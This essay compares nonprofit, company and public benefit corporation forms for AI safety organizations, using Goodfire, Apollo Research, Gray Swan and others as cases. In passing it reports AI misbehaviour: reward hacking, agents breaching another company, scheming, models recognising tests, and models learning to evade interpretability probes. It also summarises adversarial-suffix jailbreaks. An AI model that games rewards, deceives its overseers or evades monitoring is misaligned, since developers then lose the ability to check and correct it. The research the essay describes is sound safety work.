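# For-profit and nonprofit structures for new AI safety organizations

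## The legal forms and the arguments for each

AI safety organizations try to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence could do, from ordinary failures, such as a chatbot leaking private data, to extreme ones, such as AI systems that people can no longer control. Founders have to choose a legal form early. In the United States, the basic choice is between a nonprofit, funded mainly by donations, and a company, funded by investment and sales. Most founders in the field have chosen the nonprofit, often without much thought, and several funders and founders now argue that this habit is a mistake.

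Who could pay for an AI safety organization's work depends largely on the kind of work it does. Research groups usually publish for free, so their money tends to come from foundations and individual donors. Some of them work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. Third-party evaluators test the abilities and behaviour of a model that someone else built. The AI developer (a company that trains advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind), a government or a donor may pay for that. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. Developers buy it, as do businesses that use their models. Those businesses are also the most likely customers for monitoring tools, which track what AI agents do and flag or block bad actions.

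### Nonprofits and fiscal sponsors

The standard American nonprofit is the 501(c)(3), named after a section of the tax code. Nobody owns it. A board of directors runs it and typically picks its own successors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, consider this a possibly severe weakness because no shareholders can vote out a bad board. A 501(c)(3) may charge customers, but it cannot sell equity (shares of ownership). It keeps any surplus and uses it for its charitable purpose.

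The IRS's *Exemption requirements* lists the conditions for tax exemption. No earnings may go to private owners or insiders, and an insider who takes an excessive benefit can owe a special tax, as can the managers who agreed to it. The organization may not make lobbying a substantial part of its work or campaign for or against candidates. In return, donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. However, a group that is exempt because it does "testing for public safety" cannot take deductible gifts, so an AI evaluator has good reason to apply as a scientific or educational organization instead.

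Enforcing the charitable purpose is mostly the states' job. Attorneys general are the main regulators of nonprofits, according to *Charities Regulation 101*, a guide from their national association, NAAG. Their formal power is to go to court, and they cannot overrule a board on decisions that belong to the board, as the legal publication The ALI Adviser points out. Informal pressure can achieve more. The Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025) describes a review of more than a year, during which OpenAI dropped its first plan for the restructuring that critics of safety companies cite as a warning. A charity with six employees is unlikely to get that much attention, so for most small nonprofits the stronger check is probably that donors can stop giving.

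A new project can also avoid setting up its own charity by joining an existing one. The established charity, called the fiscal sponsor, receives donations for the project and handles its accounts. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) covers the two most common arrangements. Under one, "Model A," the project becomes a program of the sponsor. Its staff work for the sponsor, and its assets and any unspent money belong to the sponsor. The sponsor's board has final authority and can change the project's direction even if the project's leaders object. If the sponsor gets into financial trouble, the project's money is at risk too. The sponsor usually charges a fee of 10–15% of donations.

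Under "Model C", the project remains a separate organization and runs itself. The sponsor collects the donations, passes them on as grants, sometimes only by reimbursing expenses, and charges a fee of 4–9%. Either way, the sponsor enforces the charitable mission because it can lose its own tax exemption if a project spends money on things that are not charitable.

Convergence Analysis, a safety research nonprofit that hosts a handful of outside teams, lists its terms in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. It charges about 7% of what a project spends and wants spending of at least $100,000 a year, so the smallest project it accepts would pay about $7,000 a year to have its payroll, bookkeeping and tax filings handled. Applicants get an answer within two weeks of a first call. Leaving a sponsor takes longer because money and staff have to move to a new entity, and Northeastern University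 School of Law advises projects to agree on the exit terms at the start.

### Companies and public benefit corporations

Shareholders own an ordinary company and elect its board. In a startup, founders and investors usually share control through board seats and contracts. The company raises money by selling products and by selling equity, often to venture capital funds, which back many young companies in the hope that a few grow very large. It can reinvest a surplus or pay it out to shareholders. Nobody can enforce a safety mission unless the founders wrote one into the charter or a contract.

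Most startups incorporate in Delaware, where the law is commonly read as requiring directors to serve shareholders' financial interests. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that this constrains directors less than safety-minded founders fear. Directors may spend on safety if they believe unsafe products are bad for business in the long run. A shareholder who sues over such spending has to show bad faith or a decision so irrational that it amounts to waste. Venture investors hardly ever sue founders, because other founders would hear of it and take their companies elsewhere. They can influence a startup more effectively through board seats, veto rights, and its need for the next round of funding.

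A public benefit corporation (PBC) is also a for-profit company. It has shareholders, sells equity and can pay out profits. Unlike an ordinary corporation, it must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Section 365 also requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests against that benefit and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. It does not rank these interests. The law protects a balancing decision if the director was informed and had no conflict of interest, and if the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

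Under section 367, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares may sue over how directors strike the balance. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, a stake worth $2 million is enough, even if it is less than 2%. The people the public benefit is meant to help have no such right, and under section 365 the benefit does not create a duty for directors toward them. Every two years the company must report to its shareholders on how it has promoted the benefit, but it need not show the report to anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require it.

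Only investors can sue to enforce the company's mission, and on the whole they stand to gain the most when directors favor profit. Unsurprisingly, no such suit has been reported in Delaware, as Weiss notes. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think that a company could use its public benefit as a pretext and that the legal form would do little to hinder it.

The PBC may be more useful as protection for directors who want to put the mission first. One commenter on the post *There should be more alignment driven startups* had seen several companies fail because the founders' personal goals conflicted with what they owed their investors, and urged every purpose-driven company to start as a PBC. Weiss doubts that the form adds much to the protection that ordinary directors already have. Founders who want to keep to the mission even when their investors object need stronger measures, such as vetoes or board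 seats for people with no financial stake. These have a cost, since investors who give up control over when and to whom the company is sold, for instance, can be expected to pay less per share.

### The case for companies, and the replies

The fullest argument for forming a for-profit company is *Don't default to nonprofit*, a post from Manifund, which is itself a nonprofit. Manifund runs an online platform for charitable donations and mostly supports itself with a 5% fee on them. The post advises founders to ask who benefits from their work and whether any of those people can pay, and to consider charging those who can. Its main author, Carol, also put it on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and the most useful objections appeared there.

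Manifund's first argument for the for-profit form is that companies can grow larger. A company can fund its growth by selling equity and reinvesting revenue, while a charity has to keep going back to its donors. Mawby and Landes (2026) make the same point in *AI Safety Needs Startups*, written for BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. They cite an estimate of $190 billion in AI venture capital for 2025. One startup, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give out in a year. These figures show that investors have a lot of money, but not that they would spend it on safety. Mawby and Landes themselves call the demand for safety products a hypothesis that founders can test.

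A commenter who works at the grantmaker Longview, but wrote in a personal capacity, raised a more basic doubt in reply to Carol. The commenter argued that a few companies make most of the profits, and a few organizations may well do most of the good. Reaching the top on either measure takes something like obsession, and the decisions that lead to enormous profits rarely lead to enormous good. A company that does a lot of good but makes mediocre profits could probably have been a charity. Austin Chen of Manifund partly agreed, saying he would not direct more charitable money to Nvidia or SpaceX just because they are large. Much of the disagreement depends on how often profit and doing good require different decisions, and neither he nor the commenter had data on that.

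The proponents' second argument, and perhaps their best, is that customers give faster and more direct feedback than donors. Manifund estimates that donors take three to twelve months between decisions, and they have to guess what other people will need. Customers react within days or seconds. Mawby and Landes add that a research group can carry on for years by persuading grantmakers and fellow researchers, without ever showing that its work is useful to anyone. This is a fair criticism of donor-funded research, but a sale proves only that the product solved the buyer's own problem. A bank that buys a monitoring tool wants to stop its AI agent from embarrassing it in the short term. It has little reason to pay extra for protection against a catastrophe that would harm everyone.

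Some investors and founders who favor companies come close to conceding this. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator who now runs a fund that invests in safety startups, argues in *How profits can drive AI safety* that safety will not scale through philanthropy or regulation alone. Yet he expects that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to resolve the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems. The founder of Andon Labs, a safety startup, writes that people will pay to have AI problems solved once they start to feel them. That may be soon enough for misinformation or fraud, but with an extreme risk, the first harm could come too late to create a market.

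Equity also helps with hiring, because a startup, unlike a charity, can give early employees shares that may become very valuable. The Longview commenter accepted that Carol had a point here but thought the gap in salary was smaller than people assume, since the chief executive of the Gates Foundation earns $1.7 million a year. Charities can pay well if their donors let them. How much the lack of equity matters depends on whom an organization is trying to hire.

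The two sides differ most over grantmakers. AI safety has relied on a small circle of trusted people to decide on grants. Manifund expects funding to grow a hundredfold and does not believe that the number of good grantmakers can grow with it, whereas raising money from customers and investors doesn't require such a circle. The Longview commenter found it strange to expect far more donations and conclude that founders should seek a different kind of money. The commenter argued that more philanthropy ought to mean faster and larger grants, and that this may be the easiest time in history to start an ambitious nonprofit. Chen replied that fundraising for Manifund's own projects had stalled for weeks or months while each funder asked why some other funder wasn't paying. Carol then asked whether grantmakers are slow because they lack money or because they are afraid of funding something useless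 or harmful, which looks like the deciding issue. If they are afraid, more money will not speed them up. Much of the expected money would also come from people who own shares in AI companies, so it could shrink if share prices fall.

Profits from a company can also fund later safety work. Manifund points out that safety work has its present funding largely because people such as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, built companies first. Mawby and Landes expect successful founders to put their money and influence back into safety. This requires that the company succeeds and that its founders still care about safety afterwards. The argument is also weaker than it used to be. The Longview commenter told Carol that donors might soon have more money than good projects, and in that case one more rich founder would change little.

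Even proponents of for-profits would keep the nonprofit form for some work. Manifund gives research for publication as an example, since anyone can use a published finding without paying. Mawby and Landes are more hopeful that companies can share such work, and note that Volvo gave away its patent on the three-point seatbelt. But Volvo had cars to sell, and a company whose only product is its findings has much less room to give them away. Manifund also thinks that a watchdog over AI developers probably shouldn't take their money. That advice is more about the customer than the legal form, since a nonprofit evaluator that depends on developers' fees also has the conflict of interest, while a company that sells only to hospitals may not.

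The sharpest criticism came in the comments on Mawby and Landes' post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place. One reader wrote that safety companies have "a very bad track record" and almost always end up making things worse. This is the fear of mission drift, in which an organization's work gradually shifts from its stated purpose towards whatever brings in money. One of the authors replied that there are too few cases to call it a pattern. The best example was Anthropic, which began as a safety company and now speeds up AI progress, but has also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. So few cases don't justify much confidence in either view.

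Another reader worried that the companies' success would help developers race, because AI's unreliability slows its development and these firms would fix it. Ralston uses nearly the same prediction as a selling point, telling investors that safety startups will bring about the wider adoption that enthusiasts want. The post's author replied that developers race for money and national security and would race with or without better safety tools.

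### Manifund's tax example

Manifund also addresses the most obvious advantage of a charity, the tax deduction. A donor taxed at 37% can give a charity all of $100 in income, because the gift is deductible, but would have only $63 after tax to put into a company. The charity therefore receives about 59% more. Manifund replies that if the company form raises the chance of growing tenfold by ten percentage points, this is worth "way more" than the deduction.

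Suppose an organization has size 1 if it stays small and size 10 if it takes off, and being a company adds *p* to its chance of taking off. Its expected size is then (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 10, or 1 + 9*p*. If *p* is 10%, the expected size is 1.9, a gain of 90%, compared with the charity's 59%. The two forms are equal when 9*p* = 0.587, so being a company has to add about 6.5 percentage points to the chance of taking off to match the charity. Manifund is right that the company form comes out ahead on its numbers, but the lead is only about 20% (1.9 against 1.59).

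The company's lead depends on the assumption that the charity has no chance of growing tenfold by itself. If the charity has a 10% chance and the company 20%, the charity has the larger expected size, 3.0 against 2.8. For their expected sizes to be equal, the company's chance would have to be 12.4 percentage points higher than the charity's.

The larger assumption is that the good an organization does rises in proportion to its size. If it rises instead with the square root of size, a group ten times as large does only about 3.2 times as much good. The break-even then moves from 6.5 to about 12 points, which is more than Manifund's ten. The whole advantage also disappears if customers pull the company's work off course so that each dollar does a sixth less good. Manifund offers the ten points as an illustration and gives no evidence that the real figure is close to it. The deduction doesn't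 matter for a startup that can raise money only from venture investors, because they would not get one whichever startup they backed.

### Luthien's change of form

Some founders choose a legal form because a program they want to join requires it. Luthien, a young organization that builds safety products for coding agents (AI systems that write software), began as a nonprofit and became a PBC in 2026. It had a place in an accelerator (a short program of funding and coaching for startups) that accepted only for-profits. Luthien also found that grants moved more slowly than its market, and it was still waiting for the IRS to decide whether donations to it would be tax-deductible.

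The rule makes sense for the accelerator because an investor needs companies that can sell equity. Seldon Labs, which runs the accelerator, planned to invest in five to ten AI security teams between January and April 2026. Seldon is itself a PBC. It raised money for this batch through Manifund, which acted as fiscal sponsor, though the funding was really an investment because any returns go to the funder's Manifund balance. Seldon lists companies drifting away from safety-critical problems among the most likely ways for the program to fail.

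Luthien has prepared some defences against that. Its charter provides for a director elected by a separate "Mission Guardian" body, but the founders have postponed the appointment without setting a deadline. They hold shares with seven times the usual votes, and both have signed pledges to the mission. For now, the arrangement protects the founders from their investors, so the mission depends on the founders. The conversion itself was simple because they had assigned their inventions directly to the PBC when they incorporated it. Apollo Research, whose conversion Luthien used as a model, had to pay its nonprofit the market value of such property.

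## Goodfire, Gray Swan and Haize Labs: companies funded by investors

Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, raised $207 million from investors in its first twenty months, far more than Luthien. That makes it a good case for studying whether venture capital can pay for safety research and what investors expect in return. Gray Swan and Haize Labs have a simpler product, which combines red-teaming with protection against the attacks it finds.

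### Goodfire's founders and funding

Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, two of Goodfire's three founders, left a recruiting startup in 2023 because they had come to see AI risk as the most important problem to work on, according to Contrary Research, which profiles young companies. The third, Tom McGrath, had co-founded the interpretability team at DeepMind. He left Google in March 2024 to make interpretability "useful" by starting a company, and the three founded Goodfire that June.

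Goodfire chose to be a PBC. In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Balsam said they made it a business because selling to customers is how you find out whether your techniques really work. He was acting on the same argument about feedback that Manifund makes. Hiring probably mattered too, since Goodfire recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose researchers are used to being paid partly in equity.

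Lightspeed Venture Partners led Goodfire's first round, of $7 million, on August 15, 2024. Deng (2024) wrote in *Goodfire raises $7M seed* that the money would pay for more engineers and researchers and for improving the company's core technology. She also listed reducing catastrophic risks among the company's aims.

In April 2025 Menlo Ventures led Goodfire's second funding round, of $50 million. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, the money was for more research and for Ember, a product that gave customers access to the inner workings of their models. The round included Anthropic's first direct investment in another company, according to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*. Menlo had also invested in the first round through a fund it leads jointly with Anthropic, so Goodfire has had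 a link to an AI developer almost from the start.

Goodfire's third round, led by B Capital in February 2026, raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reported that the money was for the platform and further research. The other investors included Salesforce's venture arm and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

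### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire works closely with a fairly small number of customers. Some have their own models, and others want to adapt an open one. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that contracts start in the seven figures and that customers come from life sciences, finance, government and other large organizations. Goodfire helps them understand their models, provides guardrails that monitor a model while it runs, and adapts models to particular jobs. Balsam said much of the adaptation still relied on ordinary training methods. By September 2026 the product was called Silico, with versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision.

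Goodfire's best-known result for a customer came from its work with Prima Mente, a healthcare startup that had built a model to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire's researchers found that the model relied mainly on the length of the fragments, which the scientific literature had not linked to the disease. The customer was willing to pay for this use of interpretability, but its connection to AI safety is indirect. Prima Mente wanted to learn about Alzheimer's, though the work may improve tools that later help people check more dangerous models.

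### From understanding models to designing them

In 2024 Goodfire offered tools to understand, edit and debug already-trained models. By March 2025, before Anthropic invested, it described its mission as understanding and designing superintelligent AI. In its February 2026 funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire made the design goal concrete by saying it would put more effort into model training, under the name "intentional design". The dates don't fit well with mission drift, since Goodfire had stated its ambition to design models before it raised most of its money.

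McGrath explains the idea in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* with a toy example. Suppose you train a model on texts that solve simple math problems in the voice of a pirate. The model gets better at math and also starts to talk like a pirate. Each training example produces a gradient, which the training program uses to adjust the model. Normally the program applies the whole adjustment or none of it.

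Goodfire first splits the adjustment into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many "features", most of which can be given a label such as "pirate speech". For each feature, the researchers measure how closely the gradient lines up with it (the inner product of the two), multiply by how active the feature is, and average over the text. This produces a labelled list of what the example would teach. A person, or another AI model following written principles, could then choose to keep the math and remove the pirate speech.

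If you simply delete the pirate part of the gradient, the model learns the same thing another way, because the data still rewards it. McGrath's principle is to change what the training process rewards instead of fighting it. He says some algorithms do this, though so far they mostly handle fairly simple behaviors.

### The dispute over training on interpretability

Many safety researchers want to keep interpretability out of training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed using it as a test set, meaning a check that plays no part in making the model. If a developer finds internal signs that a model is deceiving people and trains it until the signs disappear, the model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may have learned to deceive them in a way the tool can't detect. The tool finds nothing in either case, so the developer can no longer use it as an independent check.

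The LessWrong post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* accuses Goodfire of a mistake usually called *The Most Forbidden Technique*. It argues that optimizing against an interpretability tool eventually degrades the tool. The post also grants that choosing among parts of a gradient differs from punishing a model for bad thoughts, but leaves open whether the difference is enough.

Goodfire's best evidence comes from an experiment on hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. The team trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognize them. They then trained a second copy of the model, rewarding it for writing text that did not set off the probe. The probe ran on the original copy, which stayed frozen, so the second copy could avoid detection only by changing what it wrote, not by just rearranging its internal activity.

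Hallucinations fell by half, and the probe still worked on the trained model. The researchers checked factual claims separately, using Google's Gemini with web search. The model made as many claims as before, so it had not reduced hallucinations just by saying less, and it did about as well on standard tests. When the researchers trained it too hard, it became incoherent before it learned to evade the probe. McGrath and Balsam acknowledged in the interview that researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI had found other setups in which models did learn to evade detection.

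This is a good result, but for an easy case. The researchers could tell whether the probe had been fooled because they could look up whether a factual claim was true. With deception there may be nothing to look up, which is why people want an independent check. Success with hallucinations is therefore only weak evidence that the method would be safe to use against deception.

Goodfire's founders largely accept this. Balsam said he would not currently recommend using the techniques to make a model less deceptive, and McGrath would not yet use them on a leading developer's main training run. He would first want auditing exercises to show that people could find problems in the trained model at least as well as before.

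For the longer term, Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly. Testing tools can be slow and thorough, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model, because a developer needs them only before release. McGrath acknowledges that the most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent information, so training that defeats one might defeat the others too. He calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical.

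Balsam also offered a commercial reason to trust Goodfire. The company sells guardrails that depend on reading a model's internal activity, so making models unreadable would ruin its own product. This incentive provides some protection, but guardrails that catch a bank's everyday failures could keep selling long after the signals for rarer and more dangerous behavior had become useless.

I would put more weight on whether outsiders can test the methods, and here being a company is a disadvantage. McGrath said that Goodfire holds back some of its work, partly for commercial reasons and partly so that it can still pull back if a technique turns out to be dangerous. He admitted to being "more cagey" than he liked as a scientist. The safety reason is respectable, but outsiders can't tell which reason applies to a given result.

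Goodfire still publishes useful safety research. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studies models that game a task to get a reward without doing what people wanted. The paper found such cheating in 50–96% of attempts across three open models and three common tests. Goodfire's probes caught cases that a second AI model missed when it read the first one's written reasoning. The post opens with OpenAI agents breaking into another company, Hugging Face, so Goodfire was willing to mention a large developer's failure in public. However, OpenAI had already disclosed that incident, and the new findings were about other companies' models.

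### OpenAI's interest and the investors' arithmetic

At about the same time, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand why its AI had caused security breaches, and its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. They explored buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (November 2026). They also discussed a partnership, and Altman took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

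According to a second-hand account in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire said no because it thought it could be more valuable in some other way. "More valuable" could mean more useful to the world or worth more money. OpenAI kept access to the company's skills, since in November it named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would assess its models from the inside.

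A founder and a venture investor would judge the price differently. If the February valuation of $1.25 billion included the new money, the investors in that round got 12% of the company for their $150 million. At $5 billion, their shares would be worth $600 million, four times what they paid less than a year earlier. A tenfold return would require a valuation of $12.5 billion.

Even that figure doesn't account for dilution, which shrinks the existing investors' share of the company whenever Goodfire sells new shares. If it sold 20% in each of two more rounds, their 12% would fall to about 7.7% (12% × 0.8 × 0.8). Goodfire would then have to be worth about $19.5 billion for them to make ten times their money.

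A fund might turn down a fourfold gain because its successes have to cover its failures. Suppose a fund makes ten equal investments, of which seven fail completely, two return what the fund put in, and one succeeds. If the successful one pays back four times the investment, the fund gets back only 60% of its money. If it pays back ten times, the fund makes a 20% profit. Investors in a third round usually face fewer failures than this and can accept less from each success. Some of Goodfire's investors may well have been happy to sell, especially those who bought in earlier and presumably paid less per share.

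Goodfire turned OpenAI down, so it has to grow into a much larger company or find a better offer. If buyers valued it at 20 times its yearly revenue, a $12.5 billion valuation would require $625 million a year, or 625 customers each paying $1 million. I doubt medical research can supply that many. The AI developers have far larger budgets, and they would probably pay most for help with training their models, the use that worries the critics.

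Selling them that help is difficult in practice. In the LessWrong thread *themanxloiner's shortform*, someone from Goodfire's side replied that the best techniques would probably require major changes to a developer's training system. Goodfire could hardly sell these techniques without revealing how they work, and the developer could then use them without Goodfire. This difficulty makes selling the whole company more attractive. Another commenter noted that being bought by a leading developer has worked well for machine-learning businesses so far.

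Goodfire's PBC charter allows but doesn't require its directors to refuse a sale that would harm the mission. *AI Governance*, an essay from the investment firm Variant, predicts that such charters will have little effect once keeping to the mission becomes expensive. Balsam said that if Goodfire solved alignment, it would not keep the solution to itself for profit. I see no reason to doubt his sincerity, but a later board under pressure from investors might disagree.

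### Gray Swan and Haize Labs

Red-teaming is easier to sell than interpretability because customers can see at once that they are getting a list of ways to make their own chatbot or agent misbehave. Gray Swan grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University by Matt Fredrikson, Zico Kolter and Andy Zou. In 2023 they and several colleagues showed that a computer could search for strings of odd characters that, when added to a harmful request, got chatbots to answer it. The same strings often worked on models that had not been used in the search. The company runs public contests with prizes for breaking AI models, and sells automated attacks and a filter to block them. Haize Labs, which Leonard Tang started with two friends from Harvard, also automates the search for failures.

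Their work is relevant to severe risks because a trick that gets a shop's chatbot to ignore its rules may also get a more capable model to help someone make a weapon. Companies that pay to protect their chatbots are therefore helping to fund research on misuse. They have much less reason to pay for research on models that pursue their own goals without an attacker involved. Such a model might also behave well whenever it recognizes a test, in which case many failed attacks would not show that it was safe.

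Kolter's other job creates a conflict of interest. He joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and became chair of its safety and security committee, which can hold back a new model. Under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, he sits on the nonprofit's board and only observes meetings of the company's board. This separates him somewhat from OpenAI's shareholders, but he still has an interest in Gray Swan, whose natural customers include OpenAI and its competitors. If OpenAI relied on Gray Swan's tests when deciding whether to release a model, Kolter would be judging work that his own company had sold. He could step aside from such decisions, but the committee would then have to make them without one of its leading experts on attacks.

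## Apollo Research: from sponsored project to public benefit corporation

Apollo Research, a London organization that tests AI models for deception, was a donor-funded project for more than two and a half years before it became a company in January 2026. Observers can therefore compare its work before and after investors arrived, which they cannot do with Goodfire. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had also publicly described how a company might damage its own safety research.

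### A project that might become a company

A team of eight launched Apollo in May 2023 with Rethink Priorities, a research charity, as its fiscal sponsor. They were worried about models that seem to share their developers' aims while covertly pursuing others, a behavior Apollo now calls scheming. They planned to look for it with behavioral tests and interpretability.

In *Announcing Apollo Research* (2023), Hobbhahn said Apollo might become a nonprofit or a public benefit corporation, depending on how much donors would give and whether it could find a product that both sold and made AI safer. He suggested auditing, red-teaming and interpretability tools as possible products, but was wary of the incentives they would create. Ideally, he wrote, donors or public bodies would pay for everything.

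Hobbhahn explained the danger more fully in an early forum comment. A group might build a product solely to fund its safety research, then keep moving its best people to the product because it could not survive without the income. An evaluation company could also drift toward easier customers, because only a few developers build the most advanced models, while many businesses use weaker ones and would pay well for tests of their own applications. He feared that each step would be easy to justify at the time, and that turning back would get harder because some investors would have joined for the product and some staff would want to work on nothing else. He still thought profitable safety work was possible if the funders fully accepted the mission.

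Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended about $1.5 million for startup costs and later granted almost $2.2 million for general support. After a year, Apollo had received money from seven philanthropic sources and won two commercial contracts (Apollo Research, 2024). It had grown from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. But its leaders spent much more time on fundraising than they had expected, and some of the people they wanted to hire or keep went to industry because Apollo could not match the salaries or make firm offers quickly enough.

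Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reports that the organization had solved most of its early problems, but not funding. It had enough money for nine months on average and was looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million on a recurring basis. It had also obtained nonprofit status for its own US foundation and planned to leave Rethink Priorities in early 2025. A year later, Apollo was still in the process of leaving and was now becoming a company.

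### The reasons for the change

When Apollo Research (2026) announced the change, it gave three reasons. Demand for its research and evaluations was growing fast, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand. It also believed that safety work was far behind what the risks required and had to become much larger. Finally, it expected AI safety to become a big market, which it wanted to help build.

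The first reason is weak by itself because Apollo already charged for some of its work as a nonprofit. Its earlier trouble with fundraising and hiring is a stronger reason for the change, since equity could help with both.

The expected market mostly did not exist yet. Apollo Research's *Apollo's product vision* (2026), published the same day, reports that the company had a basic working version of a tool for monitoring AI agents and was looking for partners with agent records to analyze. Hobbhahn's 2023 product suggestions had not included monitoring. Staying a nonprofit had given Apollo time to find out what it might sell before it took investors' money.

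### How the assets moved

Nobody owns a nonprofit, so its founders cannot simply exchange it for shares in a company. They usually set up a new company, which hires the staff and buys what it needs from the nonprofit. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, and the new company bought the property at the firm's valuation.

Charity law calls for a fair price because founders who run the nonprofit may also own shares in the buyer, and so gain from a low price. If the property is worth $2 million and the company pays $500,000, the company's shareholders receive $1.5 million of value that donors paid for. The rules for tax exemption forbid this kind of private gain, and the insiders could owe the special tax on excessive benefits. An outside valuation gives the nonprofit's board and regulators some evidence that the buyers did not set the price themselves.

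Even an accurate valuation would cover only part of what the donors had paid for. An appraiser can price software and unpublished tests, but investors may care more about a team that knows how to use them and has the trust of AI developers. A nonprofit cannot sell its employees, who can move to the new company anyway. A one-time payment also gives the nonprofit no share in the company's later growth. Apollo said it had been open with foundations about a possible change since 2023, so they could take this into account. It did not disclose the price or name the valuation firm, so outsiders cannot check whether the nonprofit got a good deal.

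As of January 2026, Apollo had not decided the nonprofit's future. It said the remaining money would go toward the nonprofit's mission, such as supporting the field of evaluations, the science of scheming, or policy on the loss of control over AI. The company works on all three. If the nonprofit ever pays the company for such work, the nonprofit's board will again have to make sure the price is fair.

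### Investors and donors

The venture capital firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round, its first large sale of shares to investors. Apollo said investors had wanted to put in more than it accepted, but it did not disclose the size of the round or name its philanthropic donors. The investors' money was for the product, while philanthropy would continue to fund part of the governance work and some of the research. This division is sensible because policy advice on losing control of AI has few paying customers.

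Some of the charitable money has funded research closely related to Apollo's product. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a grant to Apollo to build monitors that detect scheming in AI agents. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies contributed to the fund.

That is in tension with a rule Apollo published two months before it became a company. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says Apollo will not take grants or investments from organizations it evaluates, apart from payment for the work itself. Apollo generally asks for the market rate and refuses any fee that depends on the result. It has tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the rule would prevent an investment like Anthropic's in Goodfire. It is less clear whether the rule also covers money from a shared fund.

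### What the mission seats can block

Apollo's board started with three seats. The company reserved the third for a "mission director" and will reserve the sixth too if the board grows that large. Mission directors must be independent of the company and its funders, and they may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had been an official adviser to Apollo since April 2024. He knows the work well, but his long connection with Apollo's leaders may make it harder for him to oppose them.

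The special mandate affects what Kokotajlo may consider when he votes, but does not give his vote extra weight. On a board of three, he can cast the deciding vote when the other two disagree. If they agree, they can outvote him on anything, including selling the company to an AI developer or moving half the researchers to product work.

The table shows how many other directors would need to vote with the mission directors as the board grows. It assumes that every director votes, that a decision needs a majority of all seats, and that a tie blocks it.

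| Seats on the board | Mission directors | Allies needed to block a decision | Allies needed to pass one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

On a six-seat board, two mission directors and one ally can force a tie, but the other four directors can outvote the two mission directors if they all vote together. The mission is least protected on a five-seat board, where Kokotajlo would need two allies to block a decision. Startups often add directors when they raise money, so Apollo could reach five seats just as new investors start pressing for growth.

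The power to appoint and remove mission directors could matter more than the number of seats. In a Delaware company, shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason. Apollo did not say in its announcement who could remove Kokotajlo, and it did not mention a veto over a sale, a change to the charter or the abolition of the mission seats. Such a veto would let one director block the decisions that are hardest to reverse. A director without one can still argue, warn the others and resign in protest, and a resignation might embarrass a company that depends on its reputation for independence. Apollo said it was still working on further safeguards.

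### Research since the change

Apollo has continued to publish substantial research as a company. In July 2026 it reported that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, made models more inclined to do whatever they believed their grader would reward. A model could therefore appear to be getting safer when it had only learned what graders reward. In December Apollo introduced a method for studying why some traits become more common during this training.

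Apollo has also continued to test models for developers. Its *A Science of Scheming* lists five assessments completed between February and July 2026, compared with seven in all of 2025. Four of the five were for OpenAI and the other was for Meta. Apollo was still willing to publish unwelcome findings, reporting that Meta's Muse Spark recognized tests as tests more often than any model it had examined before. Apollo also declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, about two weeks after announcing that it had become a company. The list gives no reason, so the refusal is weak evidence of independence.

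By May, Apollo had made evaluations its second priority, behind basic research into how scheming arises. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives the reason that tests of current models cannot reveal what the next generation will do. Hobbhahn had feared that a company would move toward whatever customers wanted to buy, but this change moved Apollo in the other direction. Apollo then returned to evaluations in a more demanding form. In November, it announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff, about a sixth of those it listed in July, would work inside OpenAI for four months.

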